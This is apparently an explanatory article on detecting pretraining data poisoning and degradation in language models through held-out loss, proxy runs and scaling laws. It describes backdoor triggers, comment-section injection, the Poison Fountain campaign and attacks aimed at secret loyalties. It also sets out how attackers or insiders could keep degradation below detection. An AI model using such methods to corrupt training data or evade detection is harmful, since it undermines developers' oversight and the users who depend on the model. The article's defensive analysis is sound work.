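# Detecting pretraining data degradation through held-out loss and small proxy runs

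## What is pretraining data degradation, and where could a developer notice it?

Pretraining data degradation is a loss of quality in a large language model caused by its training text. Some of it is accidental, such as when a file is corrupted or a filter lets pages of junk through. Some of it may be deliberate, which security researchers call data poisoning. An attacker may want the model to do one particular bad thing, or may only want it to be worse at everything. The second kind of attack is hard to detect because models differ in quality for many innocent reasons, and nobody knows in advance exactly how good the next one will be.

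A developer can look for the damage in three main ways, all of which rely on the loss. They can measure how well the model predicts a set of trusted text, train small models with and without a suspect batch of data, or compare the large model's progress with a forecast made before training began.

### How text becomes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each step, the training software takes a batch of text, computes the model's prediction at every position, compares it with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual tokens slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether a text is true or well written, so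 a token of broken code counts as much as a token of working code.

The data mixture is the set of sources in the pretraining text and the share given to each. Web pages usually make up most of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.067% come from Wikipedia. Engineers store and handle the mixture in shards. A shard is one file or block of the training data, or a newly acquired batch that a developer accepts or rejects as a unit.

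During the run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters at that step, from which training can resume. Checkpoints are mainly for recovering from crashes, but a developer who discovers bad data can also go back to one saved before that data entered training, if it still exists, instead of starting over.

### Loss and perplexity

The loss is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. For a text of N tokens it is

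L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token and p is the probability the model gave to that token on the basis of the tokens before it. The sum runs over all N tokens, and because the formula uses the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00, and their average is 2.00. A perfect prediction would score zero.

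Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.00 nats is a perplexity of 7.39, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 7.39 tokens. A rise of 0.01 nats in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%, so a loss of 2.01 is a perplexity of 7.46.

A developer can compute the loss on the current training batch or on held-out text, which the model never trains on. Held-out loss is more useful for spotting bad data because training loss depends on how hard the current batch is. A batch of gibberish raises training loss immediately, before any lasting harm to the model, while a batch of repetitive spam lowers it.

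### Making a model worse, and planting a behaviour in it

Indiscriminate poisoning is adding or altering training data to make a model worse in general, rather than to cause a particular behaviour. The poison rate, ε, is the fraction of training tokens that are poisoned. In its language-model experiments, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses gibberish or language switching as the poison and measures perplexity on clean text relative to a clean model with the same architecture, token budget and optimisation schedule.

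A backdoor is a behaviour planted through training data that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters, is present. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, list "clean performance" among the measures of a successful attack. On ordinary inputs, the compromised model should closely match an uncompromised one to avoid suspicion. A backdoor attacker therefore wants the loss on ordinary text to stay the same. The attacker also needs little data to plant the behaviour, and Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough whatever the size of the model. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower the model's quality, so it can hardly avoid moving some measure of it, but that measure may be skill at code or in one language while the loss on general text barely changes.

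Some attacks fit neither description. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included a few invented endorsements, such as of Boeing over Airbus. The attack used no trigger and did not target general quality. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the largest model preferred the favoured name in 63.7% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. Their category of attacks that degrade model quality also includes making a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, which is a backdoor in the sense used above. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers more ambitious attackers, who would instil secret loyalties in an advanced AI system to seize power. Such attackers would have strong reason to keep the model performing well.

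### How bad data gets in

Bad data can enter through the open web, a supplier or partner, or someone inside the developer's own data pipeline. The best public evidence is about the open web.

HalfLife, an analysis by Graf and colleagues, estimates how likely it is that text a stranger posts in a web page's comment section ends up in a training corpus. It multiplies the probabilities of three events. The page must accept comments, which depends on the site owner. The comment must survive the conversion of the page into plain text, which depends on whoever crawls the web. The page must then pass the developer's curation, the filters for quality, language and form that turn a crawl into a training corpus. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in the archived pages with short question-and-answer texts, and 71.9% of these survived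 text extraction. Of the extracted pages, 5.5% passed the Dolma 3 filters, which gives a product of 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but that comparison holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. The estimate is generous in other ways too. The 3.4% counts all pages that show comments, but in the study's breakdown by platform only about 23% of such pages took comments without an account. If the attack succeeds on those pages as often as on the rest, an attacker without accounts gets about 0.03%. The share of tokens is smaller than the share of documents. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words, a twentieth of the text on a 750-word page, so ε would be well under 0.01% of tokens. On these numbers, comment forms look far more useful for planting a backdoor than for degrading a whole model. At 0.13%,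 getting 250 documents into the corpus takes attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting can manage. The team did not post on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked some comments, and tested only one curation pipeline.

Some people openly want to do general damage to AI systems. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers a stream of corrupted training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An insider told *The Register* that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The same anonymous insider is the only source for the report that the project's members work at large American AI companies.

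In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and had three people check 322 documents by hand. They found that 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the prose documents were defective, with broken logic the most common fault in both. They then ran the collected output through public curation pipelines. The filters of StarCoder2, a pipeline for source code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of prose kept ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the pipeline.

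The campaign's developer also announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by the participating websites. Participation may be low, however. The developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author in the project's Reddit forum, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of poisoning depends on a few people who maintain a shared service.

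The verified amounts of this output in crawl archives and training sets are tiny. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed in the first half of 2026, and nothing from one independent site that had installed the service. In two crawls' worth of FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus, the team found one page of tool output among more than 443 million documents. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, too early to include Poison Fountain. Commercial crawler operators don't publish what they fetch or keep, so the true exposure of any company's data could be larger. The StarCoder2 result applies only if someone puts the code into public repositories, where the pipeline gets its files. The team did not train a model on any of this material, so the size of the harm remains unknown.

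The public data filters that Zhang and colleagues tested check a document's form but not its correctness. Companies' private filters may be better. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that developers clean their data, and that a commercial system is considerably harder to poison than a misleading Wikipedia paragraph would suggest.

Suppliers and partners matter because few developers gather all their text themselves. They license archives, buy collections and download ready-made datasets. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone. Even an honest supplier can pass on bad data. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that spending about $60 this way could have poisoned 0.01% of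 either of two large image datasets.

Someone inside the data pipeline has none of the outsider's difficulties. HalfLife's odds do not apply to a person who can add a shard after the filters have run or change a source's share of the mixture, and an insider may know which checks the developer relies on. An insider could also remove good text. Fendley and colleagues note that nearly all published attacks insert or substitute material and that poisoning by deletion is little studied. Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues studied only people with no access to the developer's systems.

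### Where a developer could notice

A developer can first notice degradation when a shard arrives, by checking where it came from, running filters over it and having people read a sample. Filters catch crude material best. Graf and colleagues tested a newer cleaning method in which a language model rewrites each paragraph of a page in better prose. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while false claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3%. Poison Fountain's output is also fluent. A standard perplexity filter scores its prose as more natural than real web text (median perplexity of 31 against 42), and one learned quality classifier passed 42.6% of it, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl.

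Careful readers can identify defective documents, but no team can read a shard of millions. The three annotators who checked the Poison Fountain sample agreed almost perfectly on which documents were defective. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the annotators much less, so a developer could not simply automate the job. A document's origin may be more informative than its content. Graf and colleagues suggest trusting pages with open comment forms less and comparing snapshots of a page over time, and Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where people announce their poisoning sites.

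The developer can then test how the shard affects a model by comparing two proxy runs, one with the shard and one without. A proxy run is a small training run used to predict the result of a large one. As an example of the compute involved, Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four GPU nodes. A developer who rejects the shard at this stage loses only the shard.

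Once the large run is under way, the developer can compare the training loss at every step and the held-out loss at every checkpoint with the curve predicted from smaller runs. If a bad shard arrives partway through, the developer can also compare the losses before and after it. That comparison isn't possible when bad data is spread evenly through the mixture from the first step, so only an outside standard, such as the predicted curve, could reveal it. Fixing the problem also wastes more computation at this stage, because going back to an earlier checkpoint discards all the training done since.

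Final evaluation adds benchmark tests, which can reveal a weakness in code or mathematics that an average over general text conceals. A developer who tests only the finished assistant could miss a problem that was plain before instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to behave as an assistant. In the experiment with the invented endorsements, the highest poison rate, 0.1%, had moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19 points at the end of pretraining, and 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning. Disappointing scores in the final evaluation also have many possible causes, and by then the developer has already spent the money for the run.

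After release, the evidence comes from users and from comparisons with rival models, and some faults may well appear only at this stage. A model trained on code that misuses library functions could score respectably on the developer's tests and still write programs that fail for users. A user who sees one such failure may take it for an ordinary mistake, since everyone knows that models are fallible.

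## How much does bad data raise the loss on clean text?

At the rates researchers have tested, bad data raises the loss on clean text by a small but measurable amount. In one set of experiments, replacing about 5% of the training data with random tokens raised a small model's loss by 0.009 nats after 10 billion tokens, an increase in perplexity of just under 1%. An outsider posting on the open web would supply far less than 5% of the data. Estimates of the harm at such low rates are extrapolated from formulas fitted at higher rates, and these formulas give different answers for how quickly the harm shrinks as the share of bad data falls.

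### Poisoned models and their clean twins

The most direct test is in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, by Indranil Halder, Rastri Dey and Cengiz Pehlevan. They trained models built like OLMo, an openly documented family of language models, with 135 million, 388 million, 490 million, 774 million and 1.29 billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. Each training step used 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

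The team used an older rule that sets the number of training tokens according to the size of the model. The smallest model trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the 774-million-parameter model on 16.5 billion. The 39.9 billion tokens listed for the largest model are twice what the rule gives, so longer training may explain part of any difference between that model and the others.

They used two kinds of poisoned sequence, both formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant. The user's message contained a rare punctuation character repeated ten times. The assistant replied either with random characters or with a French translation of the first 300 tokens of an English document. The team made a pool of 100,000 such sequences and inserted them at random between the clean documents until poison made up the planned share of tokens. They kept all the clean documents, so one poisoned token for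 every ten clean ones gives a poison rate ε of 1/11, or 9.1%.

Every 500 steps, or about 66 million tokens, the team measured the perplexity of each poisoned model and its matched clean twin on up to 1.6 million tokens of held-out C4 text. They then compared the two models at the same point in training:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

For small differences Δ is almost equal to the gap in loss.

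Halder and colleagues found that Δ grew roughly as a power of the poison rate:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Its slope is the exponent a, and its height depends on C. At the end of the planned training budget, both the slope and the height were greater for larger models. Both also changed during training. The slope began near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At low poison rates the larger models followed the straight line more steadily.

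A small test model could exaggerate or understate the harm that bad data does to a large one, depending on the rate. Suppose that when a fraction ε of the training data is bad, the loss rises by Cε^a. In an invented example, C = 0.2 and a = 0.8 for the small model, and C = 0.5 and a = 1.2 for the large one. At ε = 1%, perplexity rises by 0.5% for the small model and 0.2% for the large one. The two increases are equal at about 10%, and at 50% the large model's is greater.

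### What the exponent means

If an attacker cuts the poison rate ε tenfold to avoid detection, the harm falls by a factor of 10^a, where a is the exponent. That factor is 10 if a = 1 and 100 if a = 2. The table starts from a 1% rise in perplexity at a poison rate of 5% and extrapolates to lower rates.

| Poison rate | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
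| 0.5% | 0.32% | 0.1% | 0.032% | 0.01% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

When 0.05% of the data is bad, the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. If a is 1 or more, low-rate poisoning barely affects general quality. If a is 0.5, a small share of bad data does disproportionate harm, although a 0.1% rise in perplexity would still be hard to detect.

### Why a smooth objective suggests a square

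There is a simple argument that a should be 2. Take a model with one parameter, θ, and suppose the loss on clean text is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. Suppose the loss on poisoned text is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture with poison rate ε minimises

(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, so 1% poison moves the parameter 1% of the way towards the poison's optimum. The loss on clean text is then ε²/2, or 0.00005. With 10% poison it is 0.005, a hundred times as much. The loss on clean text is nearly flat around its minimum, so small moves raise it very little.

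Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss, H the matrix that describes how the training loss curves there, G the corresponding matrix for the loss on clean evaluation text, and g the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses at θ₀. To a first approximation the parameters move by −εH⁻¹g, and the clean loss rises by

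(ε²/2) × gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

If the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around the clean optimum, the harm is a power series in ε, so it contains only whole-number powers. The first power also drops out if the evaluation loss has no slope at that optimum. The team calls this an analyticity barrier and takes its own non-integer exponents as evidence that real training breaks one of these conditions.

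### Why the measured exponent differs

One condition fails because developers stop training before the model reaches an optimum. In the one-parameter example, if the clean run ends early at θ = 0.1 and the poisoned run ends at 0.1 + ε, 1% poison raises the clean loss by 0.00105, which is 21 times the rise at the optimum. With 0.1% poison the loss rises by 0.0001, about a tenth as much. The exponent is now close to 1 because the clean loss has a nonzero slope at θ = 0.1, so a small shift in θ raises it roughly in proportion to the shift.

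The design of the experiment also raises the poisoned model's loss on clean text. Both twins trained for the same number of steps, so each poisoned token replaced a clean one. The poisoned model therefore trained on less clean text, and losing a small share of the data raises the loss in proportion to that share. This is an inference from the design, since the team did not measure the effect separately.

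Halder and colleagues offer a further explanation: the loss hardly curves along some directions in parameter space, so a weak but persistent push in one of them can move the model a long way. They estimated the curvatures of a 168-million-parameter model after 3 billion tokens and found very many nearly flat directions. By their estimate, lowering the curvature threshold a thousandfold reduces the number of directions below it only about tenfold.

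Training learns the strongly curved directions first and reaches the flatter ones later. Longer training therefore has two opposite effects. The part of the clean signal that the model has yet to learn shrinks with training time T, as T^(−u), and the displacement caused by the poison grows, as T^v. The exponents u and v depend on the curvatures. At the time when the two effects balance, the harm is proportional to ε^a with

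a = 2u/(u + v)

When u is greater than v, a lies between 1 and 2. Putting the curvature estimate into the formula, with the team's simplest assumptions for everything else, gives a ≈ 1.14.

The derived formula describes runs that train longer when they contain less poison, because the balancing time grows as ε shrinks. In the experiment, however, all runs of a given model had the same length. At a fixed length, the same theory gives a sum of one term in ε and one in ε². If both terms are positive, the sum looks like a power law over a limited range, with an exponent between 1 and 2 that is 1.5 where the terms are equal. The fractional slopes of the larger models might therefore come from adding a linear and a quadratic term. This doesn't explain the slopes below 1 in the smaller models, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the training and evaluation losses. The team presents the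 whole account as a plausible mechanism with several untested assumptions.

### Low poison rates and the trigger

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do because they wanted to lower general quality. They say more experiments are needed on how language models behave at small ε. Their theory also gives a specific reason not to extend the line to smaller ε.

The effect of poisoned data can be calculated exactly for a simplified problem, a linear regression in which rare examples carry much of the useful signal and the poison shifts the labels. The effect depends on how much data there is for each parameter. If each parameter has many examples, the clean ones outweigh the poisoned ones, and reducing the poison shrinks the error in every parameter. If each has only a few, a single poisoned example can make a parameter badly wrong. Reducing the poison then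 leaves fewer wrong parameters, but each is as wrong as before. For one typical setting of the regression, the harm scales with the amount of poison to the power 1 when data is ample and 0.5 when it is scarce, and simulations matched both exponents. In the scarce case, a tenfold cut in poison reduces the harm only about threefold.

A language model may contain some of each case, since common words appear billions of times in the training text and an obscure fact may appear twice. The team expects the law it measured to hold only above some poison rate, and expects that threshold to be lower for models with more data per parameter. It gives no figure for the threshold in a commercial training run.

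The trigger may have made the measured harm smaller than the same amount of unmarked bad data would cause. Every poisoned sequence carried the same ten characters and the same chat layout, in a corpus of ordinary web pages. A model could learn that nonsense or French follows this marker and leave its predictions for other text almost unchanged, much as a backdoored model does. This too is an inference, which repeating the runs without the marker would test. Faulty code like Poison Fountain's needs no such marker, so a model would have more trouble separating it from good code.

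### Random noise inside ordinary text

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tested unmarked bad data. They took samples of C4 text and, in 0 to 50% of them, replaced half the tokens with random tokens from the vocabulary. They trained a model of roughly 100 million parameters, judging by its listed dimensions, on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens. They repeated each combination of noise share and token count three times with different draws of the data, for 63 runs, and measured the loss on 40,000 held-out samples.

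The table shows the increase in loss over the clean runs, in nats, averaged over the three repeats. The clean losses were 4.403, 3.824 and 3.582.

| Noisy samples | Random tokens (approx.) | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.298 | 0.129 | 0.087 |

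More training data reduced the harm at every noise level. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of the worst mixture, in which a quarter of the tokens were random, had a perplexity only 9% higher than that of a model trained on clean data. At the lowest noise level, loss rose by 0.009, about three times the spread among repeated runs on clean data, so the effect of somewhat less noise would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

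Subramanyam and colleagues then built data quality into a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The standard form is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The new version multiplies the data term's denominator by a measure of quality:

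L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

Q is the share of samples that are clean, so it is 0.9 when 10% are noisy. In the language-model runs, the fitted values were β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Noise raises the loss by B/D^β × (Q^(−γ) − 1), which is nearly proportional to the noisy share when that share is small, so the law implies a = 1 at low rates. That exponent comes from the choice of formula and was not measured at low rates, because every noisy dataset had at least 10% noisy samples.

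The exponent also varied in the measurements by Subramanyam and colleagues. Between 10% and 50% noisy samples, the loss rose with an exponent of about 1.0 in the shortest runs, 1.3 in the middle ones and 1.4 in the longest. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan found instead that, in their smaller models, the exponent fell as training went on. The comparison is loose, because Subramanyam and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of data and scattered their noise through normal text. Still, the two studies give no common exponent for extrapolating to a noise rate of 0.1%.

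The fitted law also suggests that replacing a clean sample with a noisy one raises the loss about as much as removing it. The loss depends on D^β × Q^γ, and β and γ are almost equal (γ/β is 1.01), so the product is nearly (D × Q)^β. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude instead that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality does, because γ is well below 1. But since D is raised to the power β, γ should be compared with β, as a step in their own appendix implies. In their machine translation experiments, γ/β was about 0.7, so noisy samples retained some value there.

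At 10 billion tokens, making half the samples noisy raised the loss by 0.087 nats, more than the 0.050 the fitted law predicts. Judging by a curve drawn through the three clean results, a clean dataset about a third the size would have given the same loss, even though half the samples in the noisy dataset were untouched. The noisy samples seem to have harmed the model as well as taking up space in the dataset. If this pattern continues at larger scales, the law will understate the harm to a commercial model, which trains on hundreds or thousands of times as much text.

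### Converting loss into lost tokens

A rise of 0.01 nats sounds negligible, but scaling laws can express it as an amount of training data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the coefficients printed in the 2022 Chinchilla paper, the law is

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.937. If the model stays the same, the data term must rise to 0.173, or by 6.1%, for the loss to rise by 0.01. Because this term varies as D^(−0.28), D must fall by a factor of 1.061^(1/0.28) = 1.24, which leaves 81% of the tokens. A rise of 0.01 nats is therefore equivalent to losing 19% of the clean data, or about 270 billion tokens.

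In a smaller run, the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a smaller share of the training tokens. At 10 billion tokens the data term is 0.65, and a rise of 0.01 nats corresponds to only 5% of the tokens. The loss curve is flatter for large runs, so it takes much more text to change the loss by the same amount.

The published coefficients have known faults, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published curve fitted them badly. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and the rounding of the printed coefficients biases the law's predictions. An exponent printed as 0.28 could be anything from 0.275 to 0.285, and at 1.4 trillion tokens that range moves the data term by about 0.02 nats in either direction, which is twice the effect in question.

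Under a refitted law, a rise of 0.01 nats corresponds to losing a larger share of the tokens. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports fits to 217 of the original training runs. The fit that minimises errors in the loss itself gives a data term of 1.051/D^0.459, with D in billions of tokens. At 1.4 trillion tokens this term is 0.038, about a quarter of the earlier figure, and a rise of 0.01 nats corresponds to losing 40% of the tokens. Minimising errors in the logarithm of the loss, as the Chinchilla team did, gives 38%.

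The refits may not be accurate at this scale either. They used only runs below 10²¹ operations, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes nearly 600 times that many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The shape of the law is also in doubt for long runs. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that none of its fitted curves matched the results of a 150-million-parameter model trained for far longer than usual. The standard fitting method also doesn't show how many other sets of coefficients fit almost as well. As *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, the method searches for the five coefficients from every point on a grid, 4,500 in total, and returns only the best result.

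For a model of this size, a 0.01-nat rise in loss is reasonably read as equivalent to losing between a fifth and two fifths of its training data. If bad tokens only took up space, making 1% of the mixture useless would raise the loss by 0.0002 to 0.0005 nats, depending on the fit. An attacker would have to fill between 19% and 40% of the mixture with junk to raise the loss by 0.01 nats this way. The same rise from a much smaller shard would mean that the model was learning something wrong from it.

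## What does a clean held-out set measure, and what does it miss?

Loss on a clean held-out set measures how well a model predicts trusted text on average. It rises when poisoned data damages the model broadly, but may barely change when the poison affects only one subject, fact or trigger phrase.

The harm estimates above come from experiments in which researchers added the poison themselves, so they could easily get clean text. A developer worried about a supplier or a web crawl has to build a clean set carefully, and can't just set aside a random sample of the training data.

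### Why a sample of the training mixture misleads

Many developers hold out a random sample of the training mixture as a validation set and measure the model's loss on it. If 5% of the mixture is poison, about 5% of the validation set is poison too, and the model has learned to predict that kind of text.

The table gives an invented example of two models. One trained on the poisoned mixture and the other only on clean data, so the poison is new to the second model.

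| Text | Loss of clean model | Loss of poisoned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 2.00 | 2.01 | +0.01 |
| Poison | 6.00 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| Validation set (95% clean, 5% poison) | 2.20 | 2.06 | −0.14 |

The poisoned model is worse on clean text, yet it looks better on the validation set. The validation loss is a weighted average:

L = (1 − ε) × L(clean) + ε × L(poison)

Training lowers the loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned text, so it also lowers the loss on a validation set drawn from that mixture. The validation loss falls whenever the drop on the poison is more than (1 − ε)/ε times the rise on clean text, where ε is the poison rate. At a poison rate of 5% that multiple is 19, so a drop of 0.19 nats on the poison cancels a rise of 0.01 on clean text. A lower poison rate makes the multiple larger but the rise on clean text smaller. If that rise is proportional to ε,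 these effects nearly cancel, and a drop of about 0.2 nats on the poison is still enough.

The validation loss can also exaggerate the harm. No model can learn to predict random tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 the lowest possible loss on them is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. If random tokens make up 5% of the validation set, they raise its loss by about 0.44 nats. This is about 50 times the 0.009 nats that Subramanyam and colleagues measured on clean text, although the jump would at least draw a developer's attention to the data.

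Halder, Dey and Pehlevan avoided both errors in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* by scoring clean and poisoned validation streams separately and measuring harm only on the clean one. A developer usually can't separate poison from clean text, but does know which source each document came from, and can keep a small validation sample for each source alongside the trusted set. If the loss on a new source drops steeply while the loss on trusted text rises, the model may be learning the new source at the expense of everything else. A large delivery of good Japanese text could have the same effect on a set of English text, so this pattern is a reason to inspect the source but doesn't prove that the source is bad.

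### Building the clean set

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides a collection of held-out text and rules for measuring loss on it. The collection has 123.7 million tokens from 16 sources, divided into 546 domains. A domain is a kind of text identified by the source's own labels, such as one Reddit forum, one programming language or one academic field. *Paloma* was meant for comparing models fairly, but most of its rules also suit detecting poisoned data.

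First, the developer should know where the held-out text came from and have reason to think that no outsider has altered it since. Pages that strangers can write on are a poor choice, because Graf and colleagues found that comments could easily pass from web pages into training data. Wikipedia has a similar weakness. An earlier study by Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens. Text straight from a publisher, such as books or newspaper archives, is safer. Paloma, for example, includes *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. Offensive text can be suitable too. Paloma also includes posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, to test how models handle such language.

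The second requirement is that the held-out set was collected before the suspect data. A crawl that ended in June 2023, like the one behind Paloma's RefinedWeb sample, can't contain output from Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026. The relevant date is when the crawler saved the page, because a 2012 article fetched in 2026 may include a comment posted days earlier. An early date doesn't protect against poison that was already on the web, so the set should also have a trusted origin.

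Next the developer removes any overlap with the training data. A model that has trained on some of the held-out text may have memorised it, which lowers the loss. Suppose the model has memorised 1% of the held-out tokens, so that their loss falls from 2.00 nats to almost zero. The average loss then falls by about 0.02 nats, enough to hide a rise of 0.01 nats on all the other text.

Magnusson and colleagues searched for overlap with a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one. They compared paragraphs, ignoring those shorter than 13 words or symbols, which often match by coincidence, and those made up only of punctuation, spaces and emoji. They removed every training document that contained a matching paragraph. They did not apply the method to code, which consists of short lines that programmers repeat constantly. Searching for exact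 matches also misses paraphrased or reformatted copies. A developer should repeat the search for every new shard. An unusual number of matches in a shard is suspicious, because an insider could add the held-out text to the training data to hide a decline in data quality.

The developer then divides the set into domains and decides how much text each one needs. Magnusson and colleagues measured how much perplexity varied between samples of C4 text and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the sample size. They settled on about 100,000 tokens for each domain and a million for each source. If, for example, the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and the tokens are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.008 nats for 100,000 tokens and 0.0025 for a million. Real errors are larger because tokens in the same document are correlated.

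Much of this error disappears when the developer compares two models on the same text, since a passage that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Run-to-run noise remains, because two models trained on identical data from different random starting points will score slightly differently however much text the developer uses.

Finally, the developer freezes the set, along with the tokeniser and the program that computes the loss. Changing the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, can look like damage to the model. Suppose the old tokeniser averaged 4.5 bytes of text per token and the new one averages 5. If the model gives the same text the same overall probability, the loss per token rises from 2.00 to 2.22 because there are fewer tokens to share the total. Researchers who have to change tokenisers can convert the loss to bits per byte:

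bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both tokenisers in the example give 0.64. Magnusson and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy and prefer to keep the vocabulary fixed. Their program scores each document separately and splits any that exceed the model's maximum input. A program that joined several documents into one input would give the same model a different score.

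The frozen copy needs restricted access because an insider who could read it would know which subjects it omits and could poison data on those subjects. Recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, lets the developer check later that the set has not changed. Anyone can download Paloma, so a developer would also want a private set, and could keep the public one for comparisons with other organisations' models.

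A frozen set also becomes outdated. Text from 2023 contains nothing about a programming library released in 2025, so poisoned data about that library would not change the loss on the 2023 text. The developer can add newly vetted text each year as a separate part and keep scoring the old part, so that results stay comparable across years.

### Averages and single domains

Suppose chemistry makes up 2% of the tokens in a held-out set and bad data raises the loss on chemistry by 0.2 nats. Perplexity on chemistry rises by 22%, which is serious damage, but the loss on the whole set rises by only 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 nats, or about 0.4% in perplexity. That is barely more than the spread of about 0.003 nats among repeated clean runs in the experiments by Subramanyam and colleagues. In a set of 546 equally sized domains, the same damage to one domain would raise the total loss by less than 0.0004 nats.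 The developer needs to score chemistry separately to see the damage clearly.

An overall score can hide very poor results in particular domains. In the Paloma experiments, Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, varying only the training text. Three used corpora made entirely from Common Crawl, and three used mixtures that also included sources such as books, academic papers and code. The models trained on mixtures improved fairly steadily in most domains, while each of the other three did extremely badly in a few.

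The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of arXiv papers. That is a loss of 12.9 nats, worse than guessing uniformly over a 50,000-token vocabulary. On programs in Max, a music programming language, the RefinedWeb model had a perplexity of 21,652 and the third Common Crawl model had a perplexity of 1,409. These domains contain a lot of mathematical notation or code. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a corpus with one source and one set of cleaning filters can lose some kinds of text completely.

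Nobody had attacked these models, but an insider who quietly deleted one kind of text would probably cause the same symptom. A held-out set can reveal this sabotage if one of its domains covers the missing text. A search for suspicious documents would find nothing, because the sabotage only removes documents.

The arXiv result also shows how easily a reader can misinterpret a domain score. On another collection of academic papers in Paloma, processed differently, the same model's perplexity was as low as 14. The high arXiv score therefore mostly reflected the format of the text, rather than a near-total lack of scientific knowledge.

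Equal weighting doesn't solve the averaging problem either. Besides the usual token-weighted figure, Magnusson and colleagues computed a macro average, the mean of the domains' perplexities with each domain counted once. This gives small domains more weight, but a single extreme score can dominate the average. The arXiv score alone added about 56,000 to the C4 model's average over the seven domains in arXiv's source, so a 22% deterioration in another domain would be too small to notice.

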